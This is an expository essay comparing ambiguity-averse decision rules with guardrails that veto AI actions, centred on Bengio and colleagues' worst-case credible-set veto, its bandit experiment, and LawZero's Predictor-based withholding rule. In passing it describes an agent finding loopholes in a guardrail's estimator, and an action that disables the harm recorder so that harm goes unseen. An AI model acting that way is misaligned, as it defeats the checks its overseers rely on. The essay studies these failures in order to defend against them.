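# Ambiguity-averse decision rules as a basis for vetoing AI actions

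## Risk, ambiguity and the rules for choosing under them

In AI safety, a guardrail is a procedure that checks each action an AI system proposes and either allows or vetoes it. The check is easy when everyone agrees how dangerous the action is. But suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant proposes to raise the temperature in a reactor, and several accounts of how the reactor works are consistent with the readings so far. Under most of them, the chance of an accident is close to zero, but under one it is above a half. The guardrail has to allow or veto the action even though the readings don't show which account is right.

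Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the members vote with equal weights, the majority may outvote the one who is right. A committee that wants a guarantee can use the highest probability of harm that any member gives, because the true probability cannot be higher than that.

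Decision theorists have argued over the same choice for decades, mostly with people and money in mind. They call the cautious rules *ambiguity-averse*, and critics argue that following them leads to several kinds of irrational behaviour. Whether a guardrail has these faults depends on the details of how it works, which is hard to judge without first seeing the rules.

### Theories and their probabilities

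A *theory* here is a complete hypothesis about how the world works, which assigns a probability of harm to every action the AI might propose. A theory's *prior* is the probability a decision maker gives it before seeing the data, and its *posterior* is the probability after seeing them. Bayes' rule calculates the posteriors by multiplying each theory's prior by the probability that theory assigned to the observed data, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one.

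Suppose three theories about the reactor have equal priors, and the first gave the actual readings ten times the probability that the second did and ninety times the probability that the third did. The products of prior and likelihood are then in the ratio 90 to 9 to 1, so the posteriors are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The third theory predicted the readings badly, but its posterior stays above zero because it did not make them impossible.

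To choose between options, a decision maker also needs a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how good or bad that outcome would be. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option with a 0.9 chance of utility 10 and a 0.1 chance of utility −50 has expected utility 9 − 5 = 4, so by this measure it is better than doing nothing if doing nothing has utility 0. A decision maker with several theories first averages their probabilities, weighting each theory by its posterior, and then uses the average as the probability. The average doesn't preserve any disagreement between the theories. Ten equally plausible theories give the same average whether all ten put the chance of disaster at 10%, or nine put it at 0% and one puts it at 100%.

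The standard argument for choosing this way comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as if she assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility using those probabilities. The lesson, as Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) put it in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, is that even people who don't know the probabilities should adopt some. They also point to a gap in the argument. Savage's conditions don't determine which probabilities to adopt, so two careful people can satisfy all of them and still act on quite different numbers.

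### Ellsberg's urn

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the decision maker knows the probabilities, as with a fair roulette wheel, and of *ambiguity* when she is unsure which probabilities are right. Most serious decisions involve some ambiguity. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a 70-year-old smoker, John, who looks up his chance of developing heart disease over the next ten years. In May 2010, five online calculators gave 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53% for a man with his test results. The plain average is 36%, which none of the calculators produced, and it is not obvious whether John should average the figures, or with what weights.

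Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives a clear example. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, but the number of black balls is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 60. A player bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow."

| Bet pays $100 on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance of winning |
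|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people choose red over black, and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, each time picking the bet whose odds they know. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, show why no single set of probabilities fits these choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the player's probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to black means that *r* > *b*. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r* and contradicts the first inequality. The player's attitude to risk makes no difference, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

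The choices also break Savage's best-known condition, the *sure-thing principle*, under which a result that two options share in some case should not affect the choice between them. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, while red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow both pay $100. Apart from the yellow case, the two choices are identical, so anyone who takes red should also take red-or-yellow.

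Experimenters have found the usual pattern in students, business owners, trade-union leaders, actuaries and executives. In one study that Machina and Siniscalchi describe, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50% and found the most violations at 33%. The effect is somewhat less solid than its fame suggests. It shrinks a good deal when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the points at which people become indifferent between the risky and the ambiguous bets, and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon. This hardly matters for a guardrail, because its designers can build in whatever rule they like and need to know whether the usual choices are defensible.

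Many theorists think the preference for red over black is unjustified. They argue that the player knows nothing that distinguishes black from yellow, so she should assign each of the three colors a probability of one third, which leaves her no reason to prefer red. Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge the appeal of this kind of reasoning, and for that reason call the elegance of Ellsberg's experiments misleading. Real disagreements seldom have such symmetry. Nothing about John's calculators makes 25% and 53% symmetric, and the same is true of rival theories of a reactor.

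### Sets of probabilities and maxmin expected utility

A decision maker who cannot settle on one probability distribution can keep several. Let 𝒫 be the set of distributions she takes seriously. For the urn, every distribution in 𝒫 assigns 1/3 to red, some number *b* between 0 and 2/3 to black, and the rest to yellow. The *upper probability* of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in 𝒫 assigns it, and the *lower probability* is the lowest. Red has 1/3 for both. Black has an upper probability of 2/3 and a lower probability of 0. An event's upper probability always equals one minus the lower probability that it does not happen, so "red or yellow", which happens exactly when black does not, has a lower probability of 1/3.

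*Maxmin expected utility* ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. If option *f* has utility *u*(*f*(*s*)) when the state of the world is *s*, its value is

V(*f*) = min over P in 𝒫 of Σₛ P(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

and the decision maker takes the option with the highest V. Give winning a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, and the value of each bet is just its lowest chance of winning, the last column of the table. Red gets 1/3 against 0 for black. Black-or-yellow gets 2/3 against 1/3 for red-or-yellow. Those are the usual choices.

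The two ambiguous bets have different worst cases. For the bet on black, the worst urn has no black balls; for the bet on red or yellow, it has 60. The player therefore assumes the worst separately for each bet, rather than holding one pessimistic belief about the urn. She would make the same two choices even if she thought only that *b* lay between 0.30 and 0.36, because black would then be worth 0.30 and red-or-yellow 0.64.

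Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule an axiomatic foundation, as Savage had done for expected utility. They proved that a person ranks options by their minimum expected utility over a set of priors exactly when her preferences satisfy five conditions, three of them conventional. The fourth, *certainty-independence*, requires that mixing both options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference, whereas the standard theory requires this for mixing with anything. The fifth, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as well as either.

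Mixing can help because it hedges. Bets on black and on yellow each have a maxmin value of 0. But if a fair coin decides which of the two bets the player holds, her chance of winning is half of *b* plus half of *y*, which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used coin tosses to argue against the usual choices. Someone who prefers a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on black-or-yellow to one on red-or-yellow, should presumably prefer a coin toss between the two bets she chose to a coin toss between the two she turned down. Yet both tosses give her a 50% chance of $100, whatever the colour of the ball. Machina and Siniscalchi report that Raiffa wrote, "Something must give!"

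The maxmin formula values both tosses at 1/2, although the bets she turned down are worth only 0 and 1/3 on their own. Someone who follows the rule therefore has to reject the step from preferring each part of a mixture to preferring the mixture itself. Expected-utility theorists regard that step as a requirement of rationality. Defenders of maxmin reply that it ignores hedging, and that reply seems fair for the urn itself. It is harder to defend once the coin has landed, because the player then holds only one bet and no longer has the hedge.

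Maxmin is more pessimistic than the behaviour Ellsberg described. In his account, people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, but they don't actually expect the worst. His formula gives weight ρ to expected utility under the best estimate and 1 − ρ to the minimum expected utility over the set. With a best estimate of one third for each colour, any ρ below 1 produces the choices people usually make. The smooth-ambiguity model, a related later rule, is also less pessimistic than maxmin because it averages over all the theories, though it gives extra weight to those under which expected utility is low.

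### An action on which the rules disagree

In the reactor example, the three theories have the posteriors worked out above and give very different probabilities that raising the temperature will cause harm.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| second | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| third | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |
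| average | | | 0.0087 |

Suppose the guardrail vetoes any action whose harm probability exceeds a threshold C of 0.05. An *averaging veto* applies this threshold to the average harm probability, 0.0087, which is well below it, and so allows the action. A *worst-case veto* applies it to the highest harm probability that any credible theory gives, 0.60, which is twelve times the threshold, and so blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues test both kinds of guardrail. Their worst-case version excludes theories whose probability falls below a cut-off, but for now all three theories count.

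The 0.60 is the upper probability of harm over the three theories. If harm has utility −1 and no harm has utility 0, the action's lowest expected utility is −0.60. The worst-case veto therefore uses the same number as maxmin, with the sign changed.

Both verdicts are defensible. If the posteriors can be trusted, a thousand such actions in unrelated settings would cause about nine harmful outcomes. The worst-case veto would prevent those nine, but it would also block about 991 actions that would have done no harm. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a harmful outcome is, and heavily on the third theory's posterior of 0.01. That theory supplies more than two thirds of the average, and if its posterior were about 0.08 (with the other two keeping their ratio of ten to one), the averaging veto would block the action too. An error of that size in a small probability is easy to make.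 Ellsberg's compromise formula, applied to harm probabilities, would veto this action unless the weight on the average were above roughly 0.93, so even modest distrust of the posteriors is enough for it to give the same verdict as the worst-case veto.

A fixed threshold is a design choice. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an output when releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by a set amount.

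Critics make three main objections to ambiguity-averse rules. The first is dynamic inconsistency: someone who follows such a rule can judge a plan best at the start and then refuse to carry out one of its steps when the time comes. The second is refusal of information, because she can prefer to choose without seeing free evidence. The third is paralysis, which applies only to some forms of the rule. These forms reject any option that is unacceptable under even one credible theory, so they can end up rejecting every option. In a simulation, Bengio and colleagues' worst-case guardrail came close to paralysis, rejecting almost all actions when they set its cut-off very low so that it took in a large set of theories.

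## How a guardrail vetoes an action by its worst credible hypothesis

A worst-case guardrail needs a rule for which theories to use. If it used every theory that the data had not strictly ruled out, it would veto nearly every action, because someone can always write down a theory in which watering a plant ends in disaster. But using only the most likely theory would make it miss any danger that only other theories predict.

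In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Yoshua Bengio sketched a rule for vetoing actions. If an AI could keep track of every plausible hypothesis, meaning every one with a high posterior, it should refuse any action that even one of them predicts will cause major harm. If none of them predicts major harm, the correct hypothesis doesn't either, because it is among them. This reasoning assumes that the AI considers the correct hypothesis at all, and that the hypothesis has a high enough posterior to count as plausible.

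In a 2025 conference paper, Bengio and colleagues make the first assumption and prove the second, up to a chance of error that the designer chooses. Real theories, unlike those of their imagined committee, differ in how well they fit the data, so the guardrail has to decide when a theory has been wrong so often that its predictions of harm can be ignored.

Harm is a yes-or-no event. Designers can avoid writing a formal safety rule, but they need some process that produces data about harm. The paper leaves building that process to later work.

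### A rule for independent data

In the simplest case, the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. If the true theory's prior is above zero and no two theories make identical predictions, its posterior approaches one as data accumulate, so from some point on it has the highest posterior.

For this case, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior by the harm probability it assigns to the proposed action. The theory with the largest product is the cautious one, and the guardrail vetoes the action if that theory's harm probability exceeds C. In the reactor example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.0060, so the third theory is the cautious one. Its harm probability of 0.60 exceeds C, so the guardrail vetoes the temperature increase.

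Suppose the true theory has the highest posterior and the cautious theory is a different one. The cautious theory then has a smaller posterior, but its product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large as the true theory's, so its harm probability must be larger. The true harm probability therefore cannot exceed the number that the guardrail checks.

The rule can fail before the true theory has the highest posterior. For example, a false theory might have posterior 0.90 and put the chance of harm at 0.01, while the true theory has posterior 0.09 and puts it at 0.08. The guardrail consults the first theory because its product of posterior and harm probability is larger (0.009 against 0.0072). With C at 0.05, it then allows an action that it should veto. The proof shows that such errors eventually stop, but not when, and nobody watching the posteriors could be sure that they had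 stopped.

The independence assumption also fits an agent poorly, because the agent's actions change what it observes next, and it chooses them based on what it has already seen. The guardrail makes this worse because nobody observes the results of an action it vetoes.

### The general rule

Without independence, the true theory may never become the most probable one. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories. The first observation is a 1 with probability 0.05 under the true theory and with certainty under the false one. Both theories treat every later observation as a fair coin toss. If the first observation is a 1, the odds in favor of the false theory rise by a factor of 20, and no later observation can change them. A true theory with a prior of 0.001 would then stay at a probability of about 0.00005 forever.

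A guardrail for this setting has to consult theories well below the top of the ranking. It lists them from the highest posterior to the lowest and adds up the posteriors on the way down. A theory belongs to the credible set if its own posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, itself included:

posterior of the *n*th theory ≥ α × (sum of the posteriors of the first *n* theories).

Posteriors never rise and the running total never falls as the guardrail moves down the list, so once one theory fails the test, every theory below it fails too. The guardrail then applies the worst-case veto to the theories in the set.

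In the reactor example, the running totals are 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00. With α at 0.05, the second theory needs a posterior of at least 0.0495 and passes with 0.09. The third needs 0.05 and fails with 0.01. With α at 0.005, the third theory needs only 0.005, so it passes.

| Cut-off α | Theories in the credible set | Highest harm probability | Verdict with C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | first | 0.001 | allow |
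| 0.05 | first and second | 0.02 | allow |
| 0.005 | all three | 0.60 | veto |

The verdict changes at α = 0.01, where the third theory enters the set and goes from having no influence to determining the verdict alone. Under an averaging veto, the theory's influence does not jump, because its contribution to the average grows smoothly with its posterior.

The test compares each theory's posterior with the running total so that the top theory always passes and the set is never empty. Simply requiring a posterior of at least α could exclude every theory. If a thousand theories each had a posterior of 0.001 and α were 0.01, that requirement would exclude them all, whereas the ranked test would keep the first 100. Which 100 it kept would depend on how the designer breaks ties, which is an uncomfortable basis for a safety decision. This happens only when α is too large for the guarantee to hold.

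*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the ranked set for a system that imitates a human demonstrator. An earlier design, the pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), takes the most probable theories until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

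### Why the true theory rarely drops out

The guarantee holds because, under Bayes' rule, data can lower the true theory's posterior but seldom lower it very far. To prove this, Bengio and colleagues track W, the reciprocal of that posterior. W is 2 when the posterior is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.01, so a large W means that the true theory is close to leaving the set.

For example, if two theories of a sensor each have a posterior of 0.5, W is 2. The true theory gives a high reading a probability of 0.5, and its rival gives it 0.8. A high reading lowers the true theory's posterior to 0.25/0.65, or about 0.385, and W rises to 2.6. A low reading raises the posterior to 0.25/0.35, or about 0.714, and W falls to 1.4. Under the true theory the two readings are equally likely, so the expected value of W after the reading is the average of 2.6 and 1.4, which is 2, the same as before the reading.

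The same thing happens with any numbers. Let *p*\* be the true theory's posterior and P\*(*z*) the probability it gives to an observation *z*, and let *p*ⱼ and Pⱼ(*z*) be the same quantities for theory *j*. Then

average of the next W = Σ P\*(*z*) × [Σⱼ *p*ⱼ Pⱼ(*z*)] / [*p*\* P\*(*z*)] = (1/*p*\*) × Σ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ Pⱼ(*z*) ≤ 1/*p*\*,

where the outer sum runs over the observations that the true theory considers possible. The factor P\*(*z*) cancels. What remains is 1/*p*\*, the present value of W, times a sum of probabilities that cannot exceed one. Mathematicians call a quantity of this kind, whose expected next value is never above its present value, a *supermartingale*.

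A supermartingale can still climb by luck, but Ville's inequality limits the chance that it climbs far. It extends Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of being 20 times its average or more at any single moment. Ville's inequality covers all moments at once. As *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) explains, a supermartingale that is never negative has a chance of at most δ of *ever* reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a trader could buy the share, plan to sell it after that rise, and expect to make money.

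Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.001, so W starts at 1,000, and the designer accepts an error chance δ of 0.05. W then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20,000, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.00005. Any theory whose posterior is at least α passes the test for the credible set, because the running total never exceeds one. So if α is below 0.00005, the true theory stays in the set at every step with at least 95% probability. While it does, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one for every action the agent might propose.

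In general, α must be below δ times the prior of the true theory. The 5% limits the chance that the guardrail ever underestimates a risk, however many actions it checks over the system's life. Approved actions can still cause harm, since each may have a true harm probability of up to C.

The condition can't be much weaker without further assumptions. In the two-theory case above, the true theory's probability has exactly a 5% chance of falling from 0.001 to about 0.00005. In that case, a guardrail with α set at 0.0001 would permanently drop the true theory.

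### What the guarantee costs

The three reactor theories began with equal priors of one third, so the guarantee requires α below δ/3. It holds with a probability of at least 85% at α = 0.05 and at least 98.5% at α = 0.005. Given the same data and the same threshold C, a designer who accepts 95% can set α at 0.016, which excludes the third theory, and the guardrail allows the temperature increase. A designer who requires 98% needs an α below about 0.0067, and the guardrail vetoes the increase.

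With realistic priors, α has to be far smaller. Bengio suggests giving each hypothesis a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and a 95% guarantee would need an α 20 times smaller than that. A useful theory of a chemical plant would take much more than 100 bits. The designer also doesn't know which theory is true, and so can only estimate its prior. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this for their imitator, and advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the estimate.

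Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use the same supermartingale without having to guess. They keep every hypothesis whose posterior is more than δ times *its own* prior, and Ville's inequality again ensures that the set contains the truth at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. They use the set to estimate quantities such as the share of green balls in an urn, where a somewhat wider set does little harm. It can do more harm in a guardrail, because a far-fetched theory with a prior of one in a trillion would stay in the set as long as it predicted the data about as well as the theories did on average. If it also predicted disaster, the guardrail would have to veto. The cut-off α removes such theories, but it also removes the truth if the truth is far-fetched.

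A tiny α can still be practical if the data soon separate the theories. Cohen and colleagues built an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model of the demonstrator gives it, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. They tested it on an invented travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million models of the agent and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about three in eight of which brought a request, the imitator deferred to the agent about 487 times on average, or for about 4% of requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, every answer from the agent was informative and the imitator could always ask, advantages that a guardrail has only if its designers provide them.

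Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound that needs no credible set. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For the reactor, with δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0060/0.0167, or 0.36, which is still informative. If the true theory's prior were 0.001, the bound would be 120, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. They recommend the credible set because it avoids this division.

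Despite its drawbacks, a small α gives a protection that an averaging veto cannot. Consider two theories of what the word "harm" refers to in the data. Under the "occurred" theory, the data show when harm has occurred, and under the "recorded" theory, they show when a sensor or a clerk has recorded it. The two theories agree as long as the recording works, so ordinary data cannot shift their relative weight from the prior. Now suppose an action would disable the recorder. Say the "recorded" theory holds 99% of the weight and gives this action a harm probability of 0, while the "occurred" theory holds 1% and gives it a harm probability of 1. The average harm probability is 0.01, so an averaging veto with C at 0.05 allows the action. A worst-case veto with α at 0.01 or below blocks it. Bengio and colleagues show that, as α approaches zero, the probability that both theories remain in the set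 until the recorder first fails approaches one.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated *bandit*, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the 10 arms had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of listed features it had. Each reward also included random noise with a variance of one. Ten features allow 1,024 possible lists, and each list served as a theory with the same prior.

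If a reward went above a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was about the average reward expected from the best arm. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, which were also the most likely to cause an explosion, much as a firm's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail vetoed all 10 arms. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for various values of C and compared four guardrails.

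| Guardrail | Harm probability compared with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rule for i.i.d. data | that of the theory with the largest product | about as cautious as the general rule with a low α |
| general rule | the highest in the credible set | depends strongly on α |
| averaging veto | the posterior-weighted average | no deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C |
| "cheating" guardrail | that of the true theory | almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |

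The cheating guardrail has access to the hidden list, so its performance is the best any guardrail could achieve with a given C. Agents still die under it at C = 0.1 because the risk accumulates over many steps. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

When α was close to 1, the general rule used little more than the most likely theory and seldom vetoed anything. The agent often died but earned more reward, at least up to the point where early deaths lost more reward than risk-taking gained. When α was close to 0, the agent was nearly paralysed, as mentioned earlier, with few deaths and little reward even at the larger values of C. For intermediate values of α, the results resembled those of the averaging veto, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

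The low setting was so severe because all 1,024 theories are tied on the first step, and a small α keeps every one. Every arm has some theory under which all of its features add to the reward. The explosion limit is about 4.1, so an arm with four features has a harm probability of 0.46 under its worst theory, compared with an average of 0.07. Even with C at 0.1, the guardrail vetoes every arm with three or more features, which is about 95% of arms. Each theory's prior is roughly 0.001, so the 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.00005, and a setting that low leaves the agent few arms it can choose on the first step.

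In a further 10,000 episodes, with no vetoes and no deaths, the agent picked arms at random and the researchers checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when the true harm probability was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. The good overall figure came from less dangerous arms, where underestimates matter less.

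On this evidence, the worst-case veto has no clear advantage over averaging, but the test favored averaging. A worst-case veto protects against wrong posteriors, and the agent's posteriors were correct because the simulation drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior.

### From the theorem to a working guardrail

The bandit's 1,024 theories fit easily in a computer's memory, and their exact posteriors can be calculated quickly. Theories of the real world are too numerous to list and mostly too large to write out. This leads to several of the open problems that Bengio and colleagues name, including how to estimate posteriors quickly and how to search quickly for the cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. They hope to train neural networks for both tasks. They would also like bounds that work with partial theories, similar to the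 stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong, because a complete theory of everything relevant is unattainable.

Estimation errors matter more for a maximum than for an average. A single spurious theory that predicts disaster can block an action, and a single missing theory can let a disaster through. Bengio considers missing theories the serious danger, since spurious ones only make the system too careful. Missing theories are also harder to detect. Researchers can draw theories from a neural network and check them against the data, which exposes the spurious ones, but a network almost never produces a theory that it wrongly considers improbable. His partial remedy is to make sure the system has at least absorbed the theories in the scientific literature, so that it would overlook only those that people also overlook. The paper adds that the credible set is much harder to approximate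 than the posterior itself, and that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator.

Overcaution is another problem. Simple theories that fit any amount of data may still predict harm from harmless actions, and no one has a bound on how much this would hamper an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. The remaining problem is how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful about the general direction because estimates of the posterior improve with computing power, so a guardrail built on them might get safer as AI gets stronger. That hope concerns estimation errors, and more computing power doesn't make the required α any larger.

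### LawZero's guardrail of 2026

Bengio's more recent design drops the maximum over theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by a team he led, describes a system built around a Predictor, which is trained to estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The Predictor approximates a single Bayesian posterior, which already averages over the theories. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using the Predictor to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions.

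Before the system releases an answer, it asks the Predictor for two further numbers: the probability of harm if it releases the answer, *p*₁, and the probability of harm if it withholds the answer, *p*₀. It withholds the answer, and returns the symbol "noprediction" in its place, when

ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] ≥ λ.

Each term on the left is a log-odds, and λ is the threshold the designer sets. With λ = 1, the system withholds an answer that would multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

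LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. LawZero gives no figure for the risk if the system stays silent, but the rule depends on one. If that risk is 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. If the risk is 28% because the user could find the answer elsewhere, the rise is only about 0.1, and only a very strict trigger would block the answer.

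This rule differs from the worst-case veto. In the reactor example, it would start from the average harm probability of 0.0087, in which the third theory's 0.60 is weighted by its 1% posterior. It would then compare that average with the risk of leaving the temperature alone. If that risk were 0.001, the action would raise the log-odds of harm by about 2.2, so the guardrail would veto it at λ = 2 and allow it at λ = 3. The rule has no cut-off α, and a single theory can force a veto only if its posterior is large enough to move the average. The designers can still make the system cautious by choosing a low λ to allow for estimation error.

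The comparison with silence assumes that silence is safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that the trigger needs a separate analysis where withholding an answer is also risky, and that an agent would need a cautious default action. In the plant example, doing nothing can be dangerous if the reactor is already overheating.

The two designs also have different guarantees. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of harm under the *true* theory, provided that theory's prior is large enough relative to α. LawZero's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose released answers, taken together, raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. Because the theorem measures harm by the posterior, it leaves open whether the posterior reflects the actual danger. Both designs have little practical evidence to support them. The worst-case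 guardrail has been tested in the bandit experiment, and in July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA that it called essential to training and evaluating its system's core components at scale.

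## Whether a veto is an ambiguity-averse preference

Critics of ambiguity aversion usually have maxmin expected utility or a similar rule in mind. The worst-case veto uses the same number as maxmin, but differently, so an objection to maxmin applies to the veto only if it concerns a feature the two rules share.

### Sorting without ranking

Maxmin ranks all the options and always picks one, whereas a veto only sorts them into allowed and forbidden. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions whose highest harm probabilities are 0.001 and 0.04. With the threshold C at 0.05, the guardrail allows both, and the agent can take the riskier one because it brings slightly more reward. Maxmin, applied to harm alone, would pick the safer one. If the two probabilities are 0.06 and 0.60 instead, maxmin picks the action with 0.06, while the guardrail rejects both.

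The veto also does not depend on benefits. Suppose harm has a utility of −1, leaving the reactor alone 0, and a successful temperature increase *b*. The guardrail vetoes the increase however large *b* is. Maxmin uses the lowest expected utility across the three theories, which for any positive *b* is the third theory's 0.40*b* − 0.60, so it approves the increase once *b* is above 1.5. Expected utility, using the average harm probability of 0.0087, approves it once *b* is above about 0.009.

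Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a shutdown instruction should have *lexical priority* over an AI's task, meaning that the AI would compare options by obedience first and by task performance only to break ties. Ordinary utilities can't represent this, because a large enough gain on the task would outweigh any fixed loss. The veto resembles such a rule above C but not below it, where the guardrail treats 0.001 and 0.04 alike. An agent that gave lexical priority to avoiding harm would always prefer 0.001, however little the safer action achieved.

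A veto is thus closer to a constraint on someone else's choices than to a preference. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes its guardrail this way, as an explicit criterion in the software around the Predictor, which leaves the Predictor itself indifferent to the consequences of its predictions. Still, the pattern of choices that an agent and its guardrail produce together may be ambiguity-averse.

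### The urn as a test

Machina and Siniscalchi define ambiguity aversion as a preference for bets with known probabilities over ambiguous ones. The veto can be tested on Ellsberg's urn by treating a lost bet as the harm. The highest chance of losing is 2/3 for red and 1 for black, so a guardrail with C at 0.7 allows red and vetoes black, which matches the usual choice. It vetoes yellow for the same reason. No single probability distribution would justify both vetoes. Black and yellow together make up two thirds of the balls, so at least one of them must have a losing probability of 2/3 or less. To this extent, the veto responds to ambiguity.

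It does so only crudely, however. The same guardrail allows both black-or-yellow, which loses with probability 1/3, and red-or-yellow, which loses with probability 2/3 at worst. Separating these two bets requires a C of at least 1/3 and below 2/3, but separating red from black requires a C of at least 2/3. No fixed threshold therefore reproduces both of the usual choices, whereas maxmin does. Under a veto, ambiguity matters only when the credible theories disagree about whether the harm probability is above C. With C at 0.05, for example, the disagreement has no effect if their estimates all fall between 0 and 0.04, or all between 0.1 and 0.9.

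### Which axioms carry over

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an option assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. The guardrail fits this framework if each state corresponds to one credible theory being true, since under each theory an action is a lottery between harm and no harm. The veto can then be treated as a ranking in which all allowed actions are equally good, all vetoed actions are equally bad, and every allowed action ranks above every vetoed one. The table compares this ranking with the five conditions behind maxmin.

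| Condition | In plain words | Does the worst-case veto satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| weak order | any two options are comparable, and the ranking never runs in a circle | yes, with only two ranks |
| certainty-independence | mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes their order | no |
| continuity | no option is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it decides everything | yes, but only trivially |
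| monotonicity | an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | yes for harm, no once benefits count |
| uncertainty aversion | a random mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | yes |

A rule with two ranks satisfies continuity trivially, because the condition applies only to three options ranked one above another. Gilboa and Schmeidler add a sixth condition, that the decision maker is not indifferent among all options, to make the set of distributions unique.

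Gilboa and Marinacci explain why certainty-independence applies only to mixing with sure outcomes. Mixing two options with a third may reduce the ambiguity of one and not the other, because an option can hedge against a different option but not against itself. A sure outcome hedges nothing, so mixing with it is more like changing the unit of measurement.

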